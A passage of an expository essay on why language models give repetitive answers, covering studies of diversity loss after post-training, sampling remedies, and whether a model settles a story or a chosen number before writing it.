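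To measure such repetition in longer stories, Xu and colleagues cut each story into segments of 30 or 50 words. At every cut, a model wrote 20 alternative continuations of the story up to that point. GPT-4 then judged whether each continuation contained a plot element similar to a given later segment. If p_ij is the share of continuations from cut j that contain something like segment i, the segment's score is

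SG_i = Σⱼ λʲ (−log p_ij) / Σⱼ λʲ

where the sum runs over all the cuts before the segment and λ = 0.9 gives earlier cuts more weight. A plot turn that comes back in 10 of 20 continuations contributes 0.69, and one that comes back in 1 of 20 contributes 3.0, so a high score means an unusual segment.

Xu and colleagues scored 100 human-written stories, half from an online forum and half from summaries of television episodes, and stories that GPT-4 and Llama 3 wrote from the same prompts. The human stories scored much higher, by more than 6 points in the comparison with Llama 3. When GPT-4 instead of Llama 3 wrote the alternative continuations, Llama 3's stories scored only 0.6 points higher on the television plots and 1.6 points higher on the forum prompts, because the two models, though from different companies, were producing the same plots.

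However, the gap between people and models doesn't show how often people would repeat one another. The continuations all came from models, so a high score for a human story means that its plot differs from what the models usually write. A hundred people given the Kafka opening might also send the man left quite often. The sampling method made repetition by the models more likely too, because top-p sampling with p = 0.5 discards up to half of the probability at each token.

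Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested a wider range of requests. They took 100 open-ended queries based on real chatbot queries and collected 50 replies to each from every model, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. They measured similarity by comparing vectors that represent each reply's meaning, with a maximum score of 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's replies to a query was above 0.8. Replies from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models wrote the same motto word for word for a page about success and wealth, though both belong to the Qwen family.

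For scale, Jiang and colleagues note that replies to unrelated queries have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this baseline is too low, because two replies to the same request share a topic and format even when their ideas differ. They measured pairs of replies that answered the same prompt with different ideas and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, with 20% to 32% of pairs above 0.8. So a similarity of 0.8 alone doesn't show that two replies contain the same idea. But pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as these different-idea pairs, so shared topic and format don't explain the whole effect.

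The two teams also disagree about a prominent example. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and reported two main groups of replies, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues put nearly the same request to 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 50 times each, and had another model label what each reply compared time to. Some replies offered several metaphors. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 replies and a weaver in 13.6%, making the weaver less common than a sculptor or a pickpocket. Among the 617 replies that gave only one metaphor, 85.1% used the river, and the effective number of options was 1.86.

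Schaeffer and colleagues are right that there is no second big group, but for a user who wants a fresh metaphor, one idea with 85% of the replies is worse than two groups of similar size. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so metaphors for most other topics should be more varied. Neither team collected replies from people, so we don't know how much better or worse people would do.

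### Before and after post-training

Base models, which have learned only to predict text, usually give more varied answers than the assistants built from them. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions, at sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters. They asked each for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. The base models' answers were fairly even, with 7 slightly ahead. All the post-trained versions strongly favored 7, and Meta's chat version chose it most of the time. By a standard measure, the post-trained versions' answers were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base models' answers.

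This makes models do worse in games that reward unpredictability. West and Potts had each model play 500 ten-round games of rock paper scissors against a program that could read the model's probabilities and countered its most likely move. In a second game, the model chose a hiding place and the program searched the most likely one. The table shows the percentage of rounds each 70-billion-parameter model won minus the percentage it lost. SFT, DPO and Full are versions of Tulu 3, an open post-training recipe. The first two are named after training methods explained below.

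| Model | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu Full | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's chat version | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The branching factor, the effective number of choices per token, shows the same difference in ordinary text. Yang and colleagues measured it for Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on tasks that included stories and news, and found that it was typically two to five times lower after post-training. The gap was largest at the start of a reply, where the branching factor could fall from 12 to 1.2. If those two rates held for ten tokens, the base model would have about 62 billion effective openings and the post-trained model would have about 6.

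Post-training causes only some of the narrowing. The branching factor also tended to fall as a reply grew longer, even in base models and even when the prompt was a string of random characters. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a text with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model's own text accumulated and made its next words more predictable.

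In another experiment, a 70-billion-parameter base model wrote the replies, but a much smaller post-trained model supplied a single word whenever the base model was unsure of the next token. These words, most of them early in the reply, were enough to lower the branching factor. Yang and colleagues conclude that the base model can already produce the predictable kind of reply and that an assistant-like opening such as "Sure" leads it to do so. The chat template may narrow stories in a similar way.

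### When the right distribution is known

Nobody knows how often a story should include a dragon, but some requests have a correct distribution of answers. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) collects 448 of these. A model might have to draw a number from a named statistical distribution, give one possible output of a program that uses random numbers, shuffle a short list, or say how many of six machine parts fail when each has a stated chance of failing.

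The model answers each problem 100 times in separate runs. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the answers with 10,000 draws from the true distribution. At each value, the test measures the gap between the share of answers and the share of draws that are at or below that value. A problem passes if the largest gap is small enough, and the main metric, KS@100, is the percentage of problems that pass.

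By the usual approximation, the test allows a gap of about 22 percentage points, so a model that gave heads 70 times in 100 for a fair coin would pass. Even the best model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, passed only 32.64% of the time, followed by GPT-4o at 23.90%. The newer GPT-5.4 (15.18%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (4.70%) both scored below the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-2B (17.67%). With two answers per problem instead of 100, Sonnet 4.6 passed 97.76% of the time. Its individual answers were plausible, and the failure appeared only over many requests.

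These scores come from runs without written reasoning. Allowing it raised Nemotron's score on the text and code problems by about one point. Qwen3.5-35B did not improve, because it wrote down various numbers in its reasoning and then kept giving the same one as its answer. When Abaskohi and colleagues scored the numbers in the reasoning instead, the pass rate with 20 samples per problem was 47%, against 17% for the final answers.

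They also write that instruction tuning slightly improves the scores, but their figures for Qwen3.5-2B suggest the opposite. The base version passed 16.6% of the text and code problems, while the tuned version passed about 13.3%, calculated from its category scores. Both versions fail most of the problems, so going back to a base model would not be enough.

### What causes the narrowing?

One possible cause is the preferences of the people who rate replies. In much of post-training, raters compare two replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) argues that raters favor text that feels familiar, even if the alternative is equally good.

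West and Potts offer some indirect support. They had crowd workers compare four-line poems by a base model and two post-trained ones. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics and the most pleasant one on none. Overall preference had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. But the comparison covered only four topics, and a pleasant poem isn't necessarily a typical one.

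The training objective can turn a slight preference into a large one. A common method maximizes a reward r(y) for each completion y, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model π₀. The distribution that does this best is

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Suppose two stories are equally likely at the start and earn rewards of 1.0 and 0.9. With β = 0.05, the first becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the second, so it has 88% of their combined probability. The objective doesn't reward a model for telling both stories, so if their rewards are equal, their ratio stays the same as before.

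A preference for familiar text makes this worse. Suppose raters add α log π₀(y) to the reward, so that stories more likely under the starting model score slightly higher. Among stories of equal quality, the best distribution is then proportional to π₀(y) raised to the power 1 + α/β. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the power is 3, which is equivalent to sampling whole stories at a temperature of one third. In the toy tree, this would raise the probability of the story with "Once" and the dragon from 0.60 to 0.95 and cut the effective number of stories from 2.9 to 1.3.

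If these were the main causes, most of the variety should disappear when a model trains on preferences or rewards. Karouzos and colleagues checked this in April 2026 with Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose developers release a copy after each training stage. Two versions, Think and Instruct, go through the same three stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to imitate example replies. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse replies. Reinforcement learning (RL) then rewards replies that meet a criterion, such as correctness. A third version, RL-Zero, goes straight from the base model to RL.

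Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 replies per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the replies differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Version | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss came before training on preference pairs began. The example replies used to fine-tune it came from two other models, while those for Instruct came from several sources. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the narrowed Think model and recovered a median of 40% of what Think had lost. Karouzos and colleagues therefore point to the breadth of the training data. But the two versions also differ in other ways, such as whether the examples contain reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the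 effect of breadth.

The written reasoning itself doesn't seem to cause the repetition. When Karouzos and colleagues suppressed it, Think's answers became hardly any more varied. The main exception was a small gain on stories.

Yang and colleagues found that no single training stage was responsible for the drop in branching factor in the older OLMo 2. On a story-writing task, fine-tuning cut the branching factor of the 7-billion-parameter model by 42.3% and DPO cut it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO had the larger effect, cutting it by 25.6% compared with 14.9% for fine-tuning.

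So raters' taste can't directly explain all of the narrowness, but it may contribute indirectly. The models that wrote the fine-tuning examples had gone through post-training themselves, and a model that imitates them will pick up their narrowness along with their skills.

RL-Zero kept about all of the base model's variety on stories, but this is only weak evidence that the reward objective doesn't reduce variety. None of RL-Zero's rewards concerned creative writing, and its stories were no better than the base model's. Where a reward did apply, it could narrow the replies a lot. The last stage of Instruct removed 37% of the base model's diversity on grade-school math.

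In May 2026, Banayeeanzade and colleagues examined the token probabilities that models produce after this training. They called a token valid if an acceptable reply could still follow it, and they distinguished two faults. A model has poor order calibration if it ranks some invalid tokens above valid ones, and poor shape calibration if its probabilities don't match the number of valid replies that each token leads to.

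Requests for a random US state show only the second fault. Banayeeanzade and colleagues set the decoder to keep as many top-ranked tokens at each step as there were valid ones, without specifying which were valid. With a suitable temperature, Llama-3.1-8B then named only real states, each about equally often. The model had ranked every valid token above every invalid one but had put far too much probability on a few valid ones. Stories also show the first fault, with unusual but good next words scattered among nonsensical ones far down the ranking.

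This account is compatible with the others and describes the damage more exactly. Banayeeanzade and colleagues leave open which part of training causes it, but some of it must arise before post-training, since West and Potts's base models already slightly preferred 7.

### Why a higher temperature is a poor remedy

Raising the temperature can make answers more varied by flattening the distribution, but it also makes bad tokens more likely, and there are an enormous number of them. In the following invented example, the favorite token scores 10, nine other good tokens score 6 each, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens score −8 each.

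| Temperature | Favorite | Nine other good tokens | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.8% | 14.1% | 0.07% |
| 1.5 | 51.7% | 32.4% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 14.5% | 73.6% |

At a temperature of 1.5, the good alternatives are more likely, but one token in six is nonsense. If every step looked like this, a ten-token sentence would avoid nonsense only 18% of the time. Each nonsense token has a tiny probability, but there are so many that together they gain far more probability than the good alternatives.

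Cutting off the least likely tokens helps only if valid tokens rank above invalid ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that if the two mix at many steps, any rule that keeps the top of the ranking and rarely produces invalid text will lose an exponentially growing share of the valid texts. They also tried restricting the first two tokens of a reply to those a judge model had marked as valid. This raised a measure of variety in meaning to 0.40, from 0.33 with the best ordinary cutoff and 0.25 with no cutoff, though the scores varied widely between prompts.

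Moderate changes in the sampling settings have little effect on a sharply peaked model. Yang and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1 and turned off top-p sampling on a set of science questions. The Llama-3-70B base model's accuracy fell by 19%, while the post-trained version's fell by 3%. Jiang and colleagues raised the temperature to 2, using a cutoff called min-p that drops tokens much less likely than the most likely one. Even then, 61.2% of pairs of replies had a similarity above 0.8.

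Raising the temperature does help when answers are short and the added randomness is unlikely to spoil them. On the text and code problems of UnpredictaBench, Nemotron's score rose from 5.23% at temperature 0.1 to a peak of 39.57% at 1.2. But at higher temperatures the weaker OLMo-3-7B gave more extreme values that the true distribution would rarely produce.

### Asking for several answers at once

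Verbalized sampling changes the request instead of the decoder. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, instead of a single joke, and then picks one at random. The most typical reply to a request for one joke is the most typical joke, but a typical list of five contains different jokes. *Verbalized Sampling* reports 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in creative writing as with direct requests, and larger gains for more capable models.

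When West and Potts asked for ten random numbers in one reply, the post-trained models' numbers became much more even overall, and three of the four 70-billion-parameter versions came closer to an even spread than the base model. The models did this by avoiding repeats. Ten independent draws from eleven numbers most often contain three repeats, whereas the post-trained models' lists most often contained none. That helps someone who wants ten story ideas, but it gives wrong results for simulating dice.

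The probabilities in such a list are also just generated text, so a model can write "0.2" next to a joke it would almost never tell if asked for one directly.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made replies more varied. Any user can therefore reduce the repetition without retraining the model, which only developers can do for most models.

### Putting randomness into the prompt

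Another method is to add something random to each request, so that the network no longer computes the same probabilities every time. If S is the random addition and Y the reply, the entropy of the replies splits into two parts:

H(Y) = H(Y | S) + I(Y; S)

The first part is the average entropy of the reply once the addition is fixed. The second, the mutual information, measures how much the reply depends on the addition. Even a model that gives one fixed reply to each prompt can produce variety if different additions lead to different replies.

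Smith tried adding random characters or random words to the prompt. Without any addition, the five models produced 288 different names. They produced 672 with 16 random characters and 593 with 64. Ordinary English words such as "year fire jacket suppose" worked best, producing nearly 800 names, perhaps because the network has learned many associations for common words and few for strings of symbols. But on one version of the prompt, Opus 4.5 answered "Marcus" 111 times in a row, despite a new string of 32 characters each time. The mutual information between the string and the name, estimated from these replies, was zero.

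Agrawal and Goyal (2026) ran a more systematic test in *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*. They sent each of 100 requests, such as "Name 10 Hollywood actors", 100 times and counted the different items in the answers. Adding a random word at the start of the prompt raised the median count from 18 to 35 for the small model Gemma 3 4B, from 21 to 26 for Mistral Large, and from 16 to 18 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where 18 is still very low for a thousand items. Adding more random words didn't clearly help.

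Adding an unrelated word to a prompt may or may not change the reply. A more dependable method is to pick a hero, a place and a problem at random from lists and ask for a story about them. This is ordinary conditioning, and the variety comes from the lists. For numbers, a user can supply random digits for the model to work from. Abaskohi and colleagues cite earlier research in which leading models could convert such digits into draws from a target distribution, though they were poor at drawing from it unaided. The simplest way to get a random name is to have a program pick one.

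Another approach is to generate many candidates and keep the most unusual. Xu and colleagues built a story in steps, each time choosing the highest-scoring of 100 candidate segments. This raised the story's score by 5.3 points but took 2,000 times as many calls to the model. When they measured more finely, with 100 alternative continuations instead of 20, the story still scored 6.4 points below a human story written for the same prompt.

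### Training for variety

Developers can train a model to favor unusual replies, as long as they are good. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) does this by changing how training pairs are chosen. For each prompt, the model writes a pool of replies, and a reward model scores their quality. The most unusual of the good replies becomes the preferred reply in the pair, and the most ordinary of the poor ones becomes the rejected reply. The paper reports a 74.6% increase in story diversity at about the same quality as with standard training.

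Less specialized changes can also help. The partial recovery of Olmo 3 Instruct suggests that developers could keep more variety by using examples from many sources. In other models that Yang and colleagues tested, fine-tuning lowered the branching factor on stories from 4.05 to 2.35, and ordinary DPO then lowered it to 2.17. A version of DPO that repeatedly collected new replies from the model during training caused a smaller drop than ordinary DPO.

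Smith suggests basing the reward on the whole set of answers, by asking for a random name many times during training and penalizing the model if the answers repeat. A reward for single replies can't discourage repetition, because "Marcus" is a good answer to any one request.

### Where narrowing helps

Much of the variety a model loses in post-training consists of bad answers, such as wrong sums, that are of no use to the user. On grade-school math problems, the base Olmo 3 model was right 56% of the time and the Think model was right 93% of the time. But when the base model had 16 tries at each problem, it solved nearly all of them at least once, so training mostly made it reliable at something it could already do.

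Karouzos and colleagues also measured diversity among correct replies only, to separate the useful loss of wrong answers from the loss of acceptable ones. On a set of short programming tasks, 38% of the loss in diversity was among correct solutions, so most of it came from discarding wrong ones. On a test of following instructions, 83.4% of the loss was among correct replies, so the model had mainly stopped using other acceptable ways to reply.

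Stories have no wrong answers to remove, but their quality can still improve as variety falls. A judge model preferred stories from Think and Instruct to those from the base model more than 97% of the time, while the effective number of different stories among 16 attempts fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. The post-trained models are therefore a better choice for someone who wants one good story, but perhaps not for someone who wants sixteen different ones.

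## What can be settled before a randomly sampled story begins?

In early 2023, the similarity of ChatGPT's stories led to an argument about whether the model plans them. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist by training and the founder of a software company, said in a video talk that ChatGPT writes one word at a time and "doesn't have a global plan about what's going to happen." Bill Benzon, who had collected the Jack and the beanstalk stories, quoted and disputed this remark in a blog post, *The idea that ChatGPT is simply “predicting” the next word* (2023).

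The stories Benzon had been studying went through the same five stages: an opening scene, a disturbance, the hero's plan, its execution, and a celebration. Benzon argued that this whole sequence must be in place when ChatGPT starts to write, as a loose plan that fixes the kinds of events but not the words. He compared it to a jazz solo, where a musician improvising on "A Night in Tunisia" doesn't know which notes are coming but often knows when the solo will end, because convention fixes the number of choruses.

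Wolfram's remark rests on the token-by-token loop he describes in his essay *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* (2023). For each token, numbers pass through the layers once and nothing loops back, so the only feedback comes through the visible text. Benzon answered that a calculation using all 175 billion weights for every token looks global too. That reply is weak, because a network can use every weight without computing anything about the words after the next one.

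Benzon also posted his essay on a discussion forum, where a commenter called tgb raised two objections. tgb argued that ChatGPT keeps nothing except the tokens so far, so it has to build any plan from "Once upon a" and then build it again from "Once upon a time", and the second plan may differ from the first. tgb also argued that if a person wrote the first half of a typical ChatGPT story and the model finished it, the second half would presumably follow the usual course. The model didn't write the first half, so its own plan can't explain why the whole story has the usual shape, which on this view is just the shape stories have.

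Benzon replied that the model had read the first half and could continue it according to its plan. That seems right, because the network computes the same hidden states from the same tokens whoever wrote them. If it represents where its own stories are heading, it will do so for someone else's story too. tgb's comparison with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, also supports Benzon. AlphaGo examines future moves before choosing one, and it plays equally well from a position it reached itself and from one that someone set up for it, so a system that looks ahead can still continue from any starting point.

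Another commenter suggested thinking of the distribution over completions as a plan with decisions still to be made. After "Once upon a", there is a small chance that the next word is "horse" and the text becomes a warning about falling off. Drawing "time" removes that possibility. Two days after his post, Benzon moved in a similar direction, writing that the plan is spread over many of the model's weights and that each prediction in effect reassembles it. This can explain why story after story ends in a celebration, but because the weights are the same for every story, they can't contain the fact that the next one will be about a fox.

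### What the prompt can't reveal

Probability theory makes this last point exact. Once the weights and the decoder's settings are fixed, a sampled story depends only on the prompt and the random draws. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, write the process as a set of equations, the core of which in simpler notation is

dₜ = f(x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

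yₜ = g(dₜ, uₜ)

The network f turns the prompt x and the earlier tokens into a list of probabilities dₜ. The decoder g picks the token yₜ using that list and random numbers uₜ, which are independent of the prompt. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues separately developed the same kind of model in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024).

Let h stand for all the hidden states at the end of the prompt. The network computes them before the first draw, so they depend on x alone. If a thousand people send "Tell me a story", the network computes the same h a thousand times, both in the runs that will produce a dragon and in those that will produce a fox. For a fixed prompt, the mutual information between h and the story is therefore

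I(h; y | x) = H(h | x) − H(h | x, y) = 0 − 0 = 0

No probe or other instrument, however good, can read from h which of the possible stories a particular run will produce. This holds for a network of any size, whether or not it plans. (On a busy server, rounding can change the last digits of h from run to run, but those digits don't contain the draws either.)

However, h can still encode the range of possible stories and their odds. In the toy tree, it could represent that 65% of stories have a dragon and 35% a fox. It could also represent anything that all the stories share, such as Benzon's five stages. If nearly every story ends in a celebration, the prompt settles that ending almost regardless of the draws. So Benzon may be right about the course of the story, even though no plan for this particular story can exist yet.

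Because dragons are more likely, h might also contain a strong representation of a dragon. But it would contain the same representation in the 35% of runs where the story turns out to be about a fox.

Across different prompts, h can carry a lot of information about the output. Suppose half of all users ask for a fox story, half ask for a dragon story, and everyone gets the requested hero. Then h can carry one bit of information about the hero, enough to identify it every time. A probe trained on this mixture may be perfectly accurate, but only because the requests differ.

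A random choice can enter h if its result is in the text that the network processes before the story begins. This happens when a user puts a random word in the prompt or a model writes out reasoning before its reply. If the reasoning ends by choosing a fox, the hidden states just before the first visible word can contain that choice. A seed also fixes every draw before the story begins, but it goes only to the decoder, so the hidden states at the end of the prompt can't reflect it.

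### How the draws settle the hero

The toy tree shows how uncertainty about the hero disappears as the story is written.

| Text so far | Chance of a dragon | Uncertainty about the hero |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.65 | 0.934 bits |
| Prompt and "Once" | 0.75 | 0.811 bits |
| Prompt and "The" | 0.25 | 0.811 bits |
| Everything up to the hero's name | 1 or 0 | 0 bits |

The first draw settles 0.934 − 0.811 = 0.123 bits, about 13% of the total, and the second settles the remaining 0.811. Other trees would divide the total differently. The opening would settle nothing about the hero if every story began with "Once upon a time", but it would settle everything about the hero if the first word were either "Dragons" or "Foxes".

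This also rules out one of the two procedures that produce indistinguishable stories. In that procedure, the writer picks the hero by drawing a slip from a hat before writing the first word. A language model that samples token by token can't do this, because nothing random happens before it samples the first token.

The cache doesn't change this, although it does mean that tgb was wrong to picture the network rebuilding a plan from scratch. When the network processes "Once", it reuses the cached results from the prompt unchanged, including any that reflect likely heroes. But the text determines everything in the cache, so if the text so far is "Once upon a time there was a", no part of the system has recorded that the next word will be "fox". For the same reason, the cache couldn't hold a randomly drawn secret, such as a number that a user asks the model to think of.

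### Finding where the outcome changes

For a real model, researchers have to estimate these odds by stopping a text at some point and having the model finish it many times. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) did this at every token of a reply that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, had written by greedy decoding. At each position, they tried the ten most probable tokens, leaving out any with a probability below 5%, and collected 30 continuations from each. A second model extracted the outcome of every continuation, and they weighted these outcomes by their probabilities. In the toy tree, this procedure would give 65% dragons at the start and 75% after "Once".

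The researchers then applied a statistical test for sudden changes in the outcomes. Analyzing one reply took about a million tokens, so they used only 30 examples from each of seven tasks.

One question involved an American actress born on June 19, 1972. At first, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. At the 34th token, GPT-3.5 wrote "Mia", the first name of Mia Sara, an actress born on the same day in a different year. From then on, the continuations overwhelmingly gave Mia Sara as the answer. Other forks came at tokens that seem trivial. In one math problem, the likely answer depended on whether the next token was an opening parenthesis or the word "by".

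| Task | Replies with a sudden change |
|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |
| Multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 43% |
| Factual questions with several steps | 32% |
| Multiple-choice math | 30% |
| Grade-school math | 27% |
| Short stories | 7% |
| Tracking a coin as people flip it | 0% |

The low figure for stories comes from prompts that restricted the ending. Bigelow and colleagues gave the model a first sentence and two possible endings, only one of which was valid for the original story, and required it to finish with one of the two. The prompt alone could settle most of these cases, so the figure may not mean that a story's ending is usually settled from the start. Stories written from an open request such as "Tell me a story" might fork much more often.

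In the coin puzzles, nearly all continuations reached the same answer, and this hardly changed as GPT-3.5 wrote. Bigelow and colleagues say that the model in effect "decides" on its answer from the beginning, but it could also reach that answer by working through the flips in writing, without having computed it at the first token. A second measure in the same paper estimates how likely a reply is to reach its end without a draw that would greatly change the outcome. This averaged only 0.20 for the coin puzzles, which is hard to reconcile with outcomes fixed from the start.

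Bigelow and colleagues take forking as a possible sign that models don't plan. In their example, a story begins "Billy woke up in a". A person who meant to say "hotel" but accidentally said "hole" would probably not change the story to fit, whereas a language model might. They suggest that people usually have an intention before they speak, while models decide as they go. The contrast is fair for random choices, because the model has no separate place to keep an intention that a randomly drawn token has just contradicted. But a fork doesn't show that the network wasn't planning ahead, since it could represent a hotel story after "in a" and a story about a hole one token later.

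### Decisions that come back

A sudden change in the outcome is good evidence that something happened at that token. A statement's presence in the text is weaker evidence, because the model might have made the same statement later anyway. *Thought Branches* (2025), which studies written reasoning, measures a sentence's resilience, the number of times its content has to be removed before it stops reappearing later in the text. If a fox keeps reappearing in a story after a researcher removes the sentence that introduced it, something earlier in the text must already make foxes likely.

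In *Thought Anchors* (2025), resampling a sentence that carried out a calculation usually produced another calculation, while resampling a sentence that proposed a plan more often produced a different kind of sentence. The text before a written plan therefore seems to constrain the next sentence less than the text before a calculation does.

In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) used resampling to separate choices settled by the prompt from those settled by the reasoning. They tested four open reasoning models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on questions with two possible outcomes, such as refusing a request or complying. Each model answered each prompt ten times. Depending on the model and the set of questions, between 23% and 88% of prompts produced both outcomes. For the other prompts, the researchers say,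 the model had effectively decided before it began to reason. Ten answers are too few to be sure, since an outcome with a 5% chance would fail to appear in them 60% of the time.

For the prompts with mixed outcomes, they cut the replies after each sentence and had the model finish each partial reply ten times. In one example, the model complied in 70% of continuations when its reasoning began with "Okay, so I need to" and in 40% when it began with "Alright, so I need to". With ten continuations each, that is seven against four, which could easily be chance. Less surprisingly, sentences that weighed up one of the two options often changed the odds.

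Intervening on a model's hidden states is another way to find when an outcome is settled. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.2 3B a problem about the price of a book, whose right answer was a 3% profit. They collected 500 replies that gave this answer and 500 that didn't, and subtracted the average hidden state of the second group from that of the first. They then steered the model by adding this difference to its hidden states as it wrote, which made the right answer more likely. Steering worked fairly well until the 114th token, where the model wrote "loss", and hardly at all afterward. Across the positions in this example, its success correlated at 0.57 with the original probability of the right answer. They conclude that steering works best while a model is still uncertain, though they examined only four examples because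 the resampling takes so much computation.

### Replaying the same draws

Resampling uses new random numbers for each continuation, so it shows what usually follows a change in the text. Finding out what this particular story would have been if one word had been different requires keeping the random numbers the same.

Chatzi and colleagues do this with the Gumbel-max trick, a sampling method that picks each token with its usual probability. At each step, the decoder takes the logarithm of every token's probability, adds a separate random number to each, and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, which is shaped like a lopsided bell. If the software saves the state of its random number generator at each step, it can reuse the same numbers after someone edits the text.

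Suppose that in the toy tree the random numbers for the hero are 0.2 for the dragon and 0.8 for the fox.

| First word | Total for the dragon | Total for the fox | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | ln 0.75 + 0.2 = −0.09 | ln 0.25 + 0.8 = −0.59 | dragon |
| The | ln 0.25 + 0.2 = −1.19 | ln 0.75 + 0.8 = 0.51 | fox |

So this story would have been about a fox if it had begun with "The". With some other random numbers, it would still have been about a dragon. Over many stories that begin with "Once", changing the first word to "The" and replaying the draws keeps every fox but only one dragon in three. Half of the stories keep their hero, compared with 37.5% when the draws after the edit are new. Every fox stays because the edit makes a fox more likely. In general, a replay with Gumbel sampling always keeps the original token unless the edit raises another token's probability by a larger factor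 than the original token's.

Chatzi and colleagues tried this on a fantasy story that Llama 3 8B wrote at a temperature of 0.9. Captain Lyra searches for the Golden Isle, finds a chest of gold there and sees the island fade away, having lost the love of her crew and family. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model rewrite the rest. With new random draws, the story departed from the original after a few words and ended with a vanishing goddess and a carved box. With the original draws, it stayed the same until the captain sighted the island, after which her wish for her lost love to return came true.

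A different name turned a sad ending into a happy one while the random numbers stayed the same. Neither the prompt nor the random numbers alone had settled the ending. Chatzi and colleagues also changed single tokens in answers to 2,000 chatbot questions, using Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B. For both models, reusing the original random numbers kept the rest of the answer closer to the original than drawing new ones did.

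The researchers acknowledge that the method is limited because different ways of sampling can give every token the same probability and still lead to different text after the same edit. The story about Maeve is what Llama 3 would have written with this particular sampler, and the network's probabilities alone don't determine that story.

Ravfogel and colleagues extend the idea to texts whose random numbers nobody saved. They work backward from a finished text, drawing random numbers that would have made the model choose each of its tokens, and then reuse those numbers with a modified model. For example, they edited the weights of GPT2-XL so that it would place the Louvre in Rome, then regenerated sentences in which the original model had placed it in Paris. Rome appeared in 54.6% of the new versions, and the rest still had Paris. Other details changed too. In one sentence, the museum's founding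 date changed from 1308 to 1108, and its founder became a pope.

They also replayed 500 texts that began with the opening words of Wikipedia sentences and were mostly unrelated to the edits. Even the most precise modifications tested, edits to a single fact, changed these texts by 10% to 15%. Small differences in early tokens build up because every later token depends on them. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recovered random numbers as an adjustable control that keeps a rewritten student text close to the original.

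### Three meanings of "in advance"

People who ask whether a model has worked out its story in advance may mean that the story is determined, that someone could predict it, or that the network represents it and uses that representation to write it.

A story is determined if the available facts leave only one possibility, so whether it is determined depends on which facts one counts. Given the weights, the settings and repeatable arithmetic, the prompt and the seed together determine a sampled story, but the prompt alone doesn't. With greedy decoding, the prompt is enough. In either case, the story can be determined before anything has computed it.

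A story is predictable from a model's hidden states if inspecting them improves the forecast of it. Before the first random draw for a given prompt, inspecting them can improve only the estimate of how likely each story is. After some draws, the hidden states can reveal more about the story, but so can the text. Zur and colleagues could predict a Llama model's likely answers fairly well even from the hidden states of a different model that had processed the same text, although Llama's own worked better. Successful prediction therefore doesn't show that the network uses the information.

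Only the third meaning deserves to be called planning. Kortukov and colleagues cite Hanna and Ameisen's definition, which requires an internal representation that helps cause both a later token and the words that prepare for it. Researchers can test for this by changing the representation and checking whether the words change, as they have done with rhymes.

Planning in this sense doesn't require the story to be determined. At the end of the prompt, a network could represent a dragon and use that representation to make a castle and a hoard of gold more likely in the opening lines. The decoder could still sample "fox" when the hero appears, and the fox would then have both.

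## Does a model told to think of a number pick one?

In the comments on Benzon's essay, rif a. saurous proposed a thought experiment. A user tells ChatGPT to think of a number between 1 and 100, say only "Ready" once it has one, and then truthfully answer yes/no questions about the number. saurous thought ChatGPT would not have chosen a number by the time it said "Ready", and expected the questioning to determine the number. In that case, different questions could lead to different numbers even with the same random seed.

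A model that writes only "Ready" can't think of 37 in one game and 62 in the next, as a person can, because the text up to that point is the same in every game, and so are the hidden states computed from it. But the network might still represent the same number in every game, perhaps a favorite such as 37. It takes experiments to find out whether it does.

### Twenty questions

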